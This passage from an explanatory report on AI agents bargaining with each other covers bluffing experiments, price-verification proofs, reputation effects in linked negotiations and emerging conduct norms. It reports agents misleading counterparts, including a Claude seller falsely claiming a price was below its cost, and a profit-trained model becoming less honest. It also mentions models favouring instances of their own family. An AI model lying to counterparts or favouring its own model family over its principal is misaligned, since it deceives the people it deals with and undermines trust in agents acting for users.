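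Revealing a value to the other side didn't hurt in this experiment either. Buyers won 48% of the surplus on average when neither side knew the other's value, and 65% when only the seller knew the buyer's. Sellers also gained when only the buyer was informed. Uninformed agents often opened with a price beyond the other side's limit, while informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more. This is only weak evidence that a principal can safely disclose its limit, because a seller trained to exploit that information might behave very differently.

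Informed agents were seldom candid. Another language model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". In one game, a Claude seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 4 is complete trust. Other judges gave different scores but ranked the results similarly. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to increase its profit, it got better deals and became less honest.

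Bluffing can also prevent a deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' games, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40 and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private notes but told the buyer that $25 was below its cost. The buyer then offered $26, said this was the best it could do, which was nearly true, and threatened to walk away. The seller claimed that $26 was below its cost too, and lost the deal and a profit of $3.60.

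Suppose the buyer in the $60/$100 sale offers $75 and calls it final. Accepting gives the seller $15. If the seller holds out for $80 and the buyer was bluffing, it gets $20 one round later, worth $18. If the buyer meant it, the seller gets nothing. Let q be the share of such statements that are true. The seller should accept if

15 > 18(1 − q), or q > 1/6

Unverified final offers can therefore shorten talks even if most of them are bluffs. But because they work, more buyers have a reason to bluff. Once fewer than one in six are genuine, sellers refuse them. Buyers who were bluffing then bargain for an extra round, and buyers whose offers really were final leave without a deal.

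### What a proof can establish

Verification could restore trust, but only if it covers the point the two sides dispute. Xie distinguishes between proving what a seller's data show about an item's value and proving that the seller's agent followed a promised pricing rule.

Suppose a buyer's agent must keep at least 20% of an item's estimated value for its principal. It estimates the value at $100, so it will pay up to $80, but the seller asks for $88. If the seller proves that its data indicate a higher value, and the agent raises its estimate to $110, the limit rises to $88 and the sale goes ahead. Proving that the seller followed a fair pricing rule would not help, because the agent's limit would stay at $80.

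Now suppose that both sides agree on a value of $100 and the seller asks for $78. The buyer's agent suspects that the seller broke its pricing rule, perhaps by using data about the buyer's budget that it had promised not to use. If the agent puts the chance of a breach at 50% and the harm to its principal at $10, the expected loss of $5 exceeds the $2 it would gain beyond its required 20%, so it refuses. Proof that the seller followed the rule would save the sale, but more evidence about value would not help.

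Neither proof shows what the item is really worth. A complete check of the price also has to cover the agent's authority, the data it used and the code that set the price. Xie's simplest version multiplies the three coverage rates, so checking 90% of each part covers only 73% of the whole chain.

Sellers can also use proof to extract more from buyers. If the buyer would have paid $80 anyway, proving a higher value lets the seller charge $88, so the seller would spend up to $8 on proof that only moves money from the buyer. Xie cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total gains by 23%, even though most consumers paid less. But sellers may provide too little proof of restraint, because they don't count the inspection costs it would save buyers.

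Xie describes a protocol that could compare a price with the buyer's committed limit without disclosing the limit. An agent might use something similar to prove that it cannot pay $90. But if the seller could ask for the same proof at $85 and $80, it would soon work out the limit. Xie's model involves a single offer and no haggling, so it predicts which sales go through but not how long talks last. A proof shortens talks only if checking it takes less time than the argument it replaces.

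### When giving in to one party weakens a bargainer against another

Bluffing or making greedy offers may hurt a bargainer later. In Xie's model, an offer above the buyer's limit damages the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, as long as the buyer can tell who made it. A seller that can reappear under a new name avoids this damage.

Reputation can also link simultaneous negotiations. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central party that bargains with two others while each watches the other's talks. Any of the three might be a stubborn type who never gives in, and the central party is either stubborn in both disputes or in neither. If it gives in to one opponent, it reveals to the other that it is flexible, so in equilibrium it gives in to both at once.

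Suppose a firm bargains with two suppliers over deals worth $100 each. Every party demands 60%, and interest is 10% an hour, as in the earlier two-party example. The strong supplier is initially thought 10% likely to be stubborn, the firm 2% and the weak supplier 1%. In separate talks, the firm has an 80% chance of giving in to the strong supplier at the start, and the weak supplier has a 50% chance of giving in to the firm.

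In linked talks, the strong supplier waits at first. If the firm gives in, it now loses its preferred terms in both deals, so it is willing to hold out only if the weak supplier concedes at a rate of 40% an hour instead of 20%. The weak supplier's reputation therefore grows faster while it holds out, and it no longer has to concede at the start. Instead, the firm gives in to both suppliers at the start with probability 37%. The table shows what each party expects if it is not stubborn, and the average wait in disputes that eventually end.

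| | Separate talks | Linked talks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from both deals | $90 | $80 |
| Strong supplier's gain | $56 | $51 |
| Weak supplier's gain | $40 | $47 |
| Wait for the strong supplier's deal | 28 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Wait for the weak supplier's deal | 75 minutes | 64 minutes |

Linking the talks shortens one dispute slightly and makes the other three times as long. If the firm had started with the strongest reputation, linking would have changed nothing. Hiding who conceded doesn't fully separate the talks. An outsider that learns only of an agreement may infer that the central party is flexible, and the central party may then concede immediately in the remaining dispute.

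### One model serving many principals

Thousands of principals may use the same AI model, and the other side may learn how that model usually behaves. No experiment appears to have tested the reputation model in this situation, so applying it here is an inference. If sellers notice that a model's buyer agents tend to give in after four rounds, they have a reason to wait for the fifth with every buyer who uses it. One buyer's early concession could then lengthen another buyer's talks.

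The incentives also differ from those of the firm with two suppliers, which holds out partly because it would lose the other deal if it gave in. A buyer whose agent gives in does not bear the losses this causes other buyers, so it has no reason to protect the model's reputation. The model's provider might have a reason to protect it, but an agent trained to hold out for the sake of other customers would no longer be acting purely for its principal.

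Knowing which model an agent runs on gives only limited information about how it will bargain, because its instructions also matter. In *Agentic Interactions*, who wrote an agent's instructions predicted most of the variation in outcomes, so two agents on the same model may bargain quite differently. But they could still share some habits even when their instructions differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results across a system.

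The two sides might also run on the same model. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for instances of their own model family than for other models. If this carried over to bargaining, which is again an inference, two agents from the same family might settle sooner, but on terms that one of the principals would not have chosen.

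### What a negotiating agent owes the other side

Developers have begun to discuss rules of conduct for these agents, but there is little law on how they should behave. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a legal trade article about Project Deal, says in its headline that the legal frameworks don't exist. No bar association or regulator appears to have issued rules specifically on how negotiating agents should treat each other.

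*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms, reportedly to learn how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, and that the company declined to comment.

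One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, stating the agent's task and rules. In Xie's terms, this could prove what the principal authorised if the agent could show it to the other side, but it could not prove that the agent obeyed. Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and suggested that agents may need certification and a test of whether they have understood their client.

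Lawyers' own rules would not end bluffing. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid false statements of material fact to the other side, but under an official comment, estimates of price and intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore usually call an offer final without meaning it.

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude sets a stricter standard. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. The seller that lied about its $22.40 cost was a Claude model, so the standard does not reliably determine what the agents do.

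A principal may lose little by using a considerate agent. For Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the book-trading agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the considerate agents accepted a less desirable book so that nobody was left without one, 凤凰网 reports.

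Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Both choices affect how long bargaining lasts, because each check can add a wait for a person's reply, and an agent that trusts nobody will keep haggling after the other side has truthfully stated its limit.
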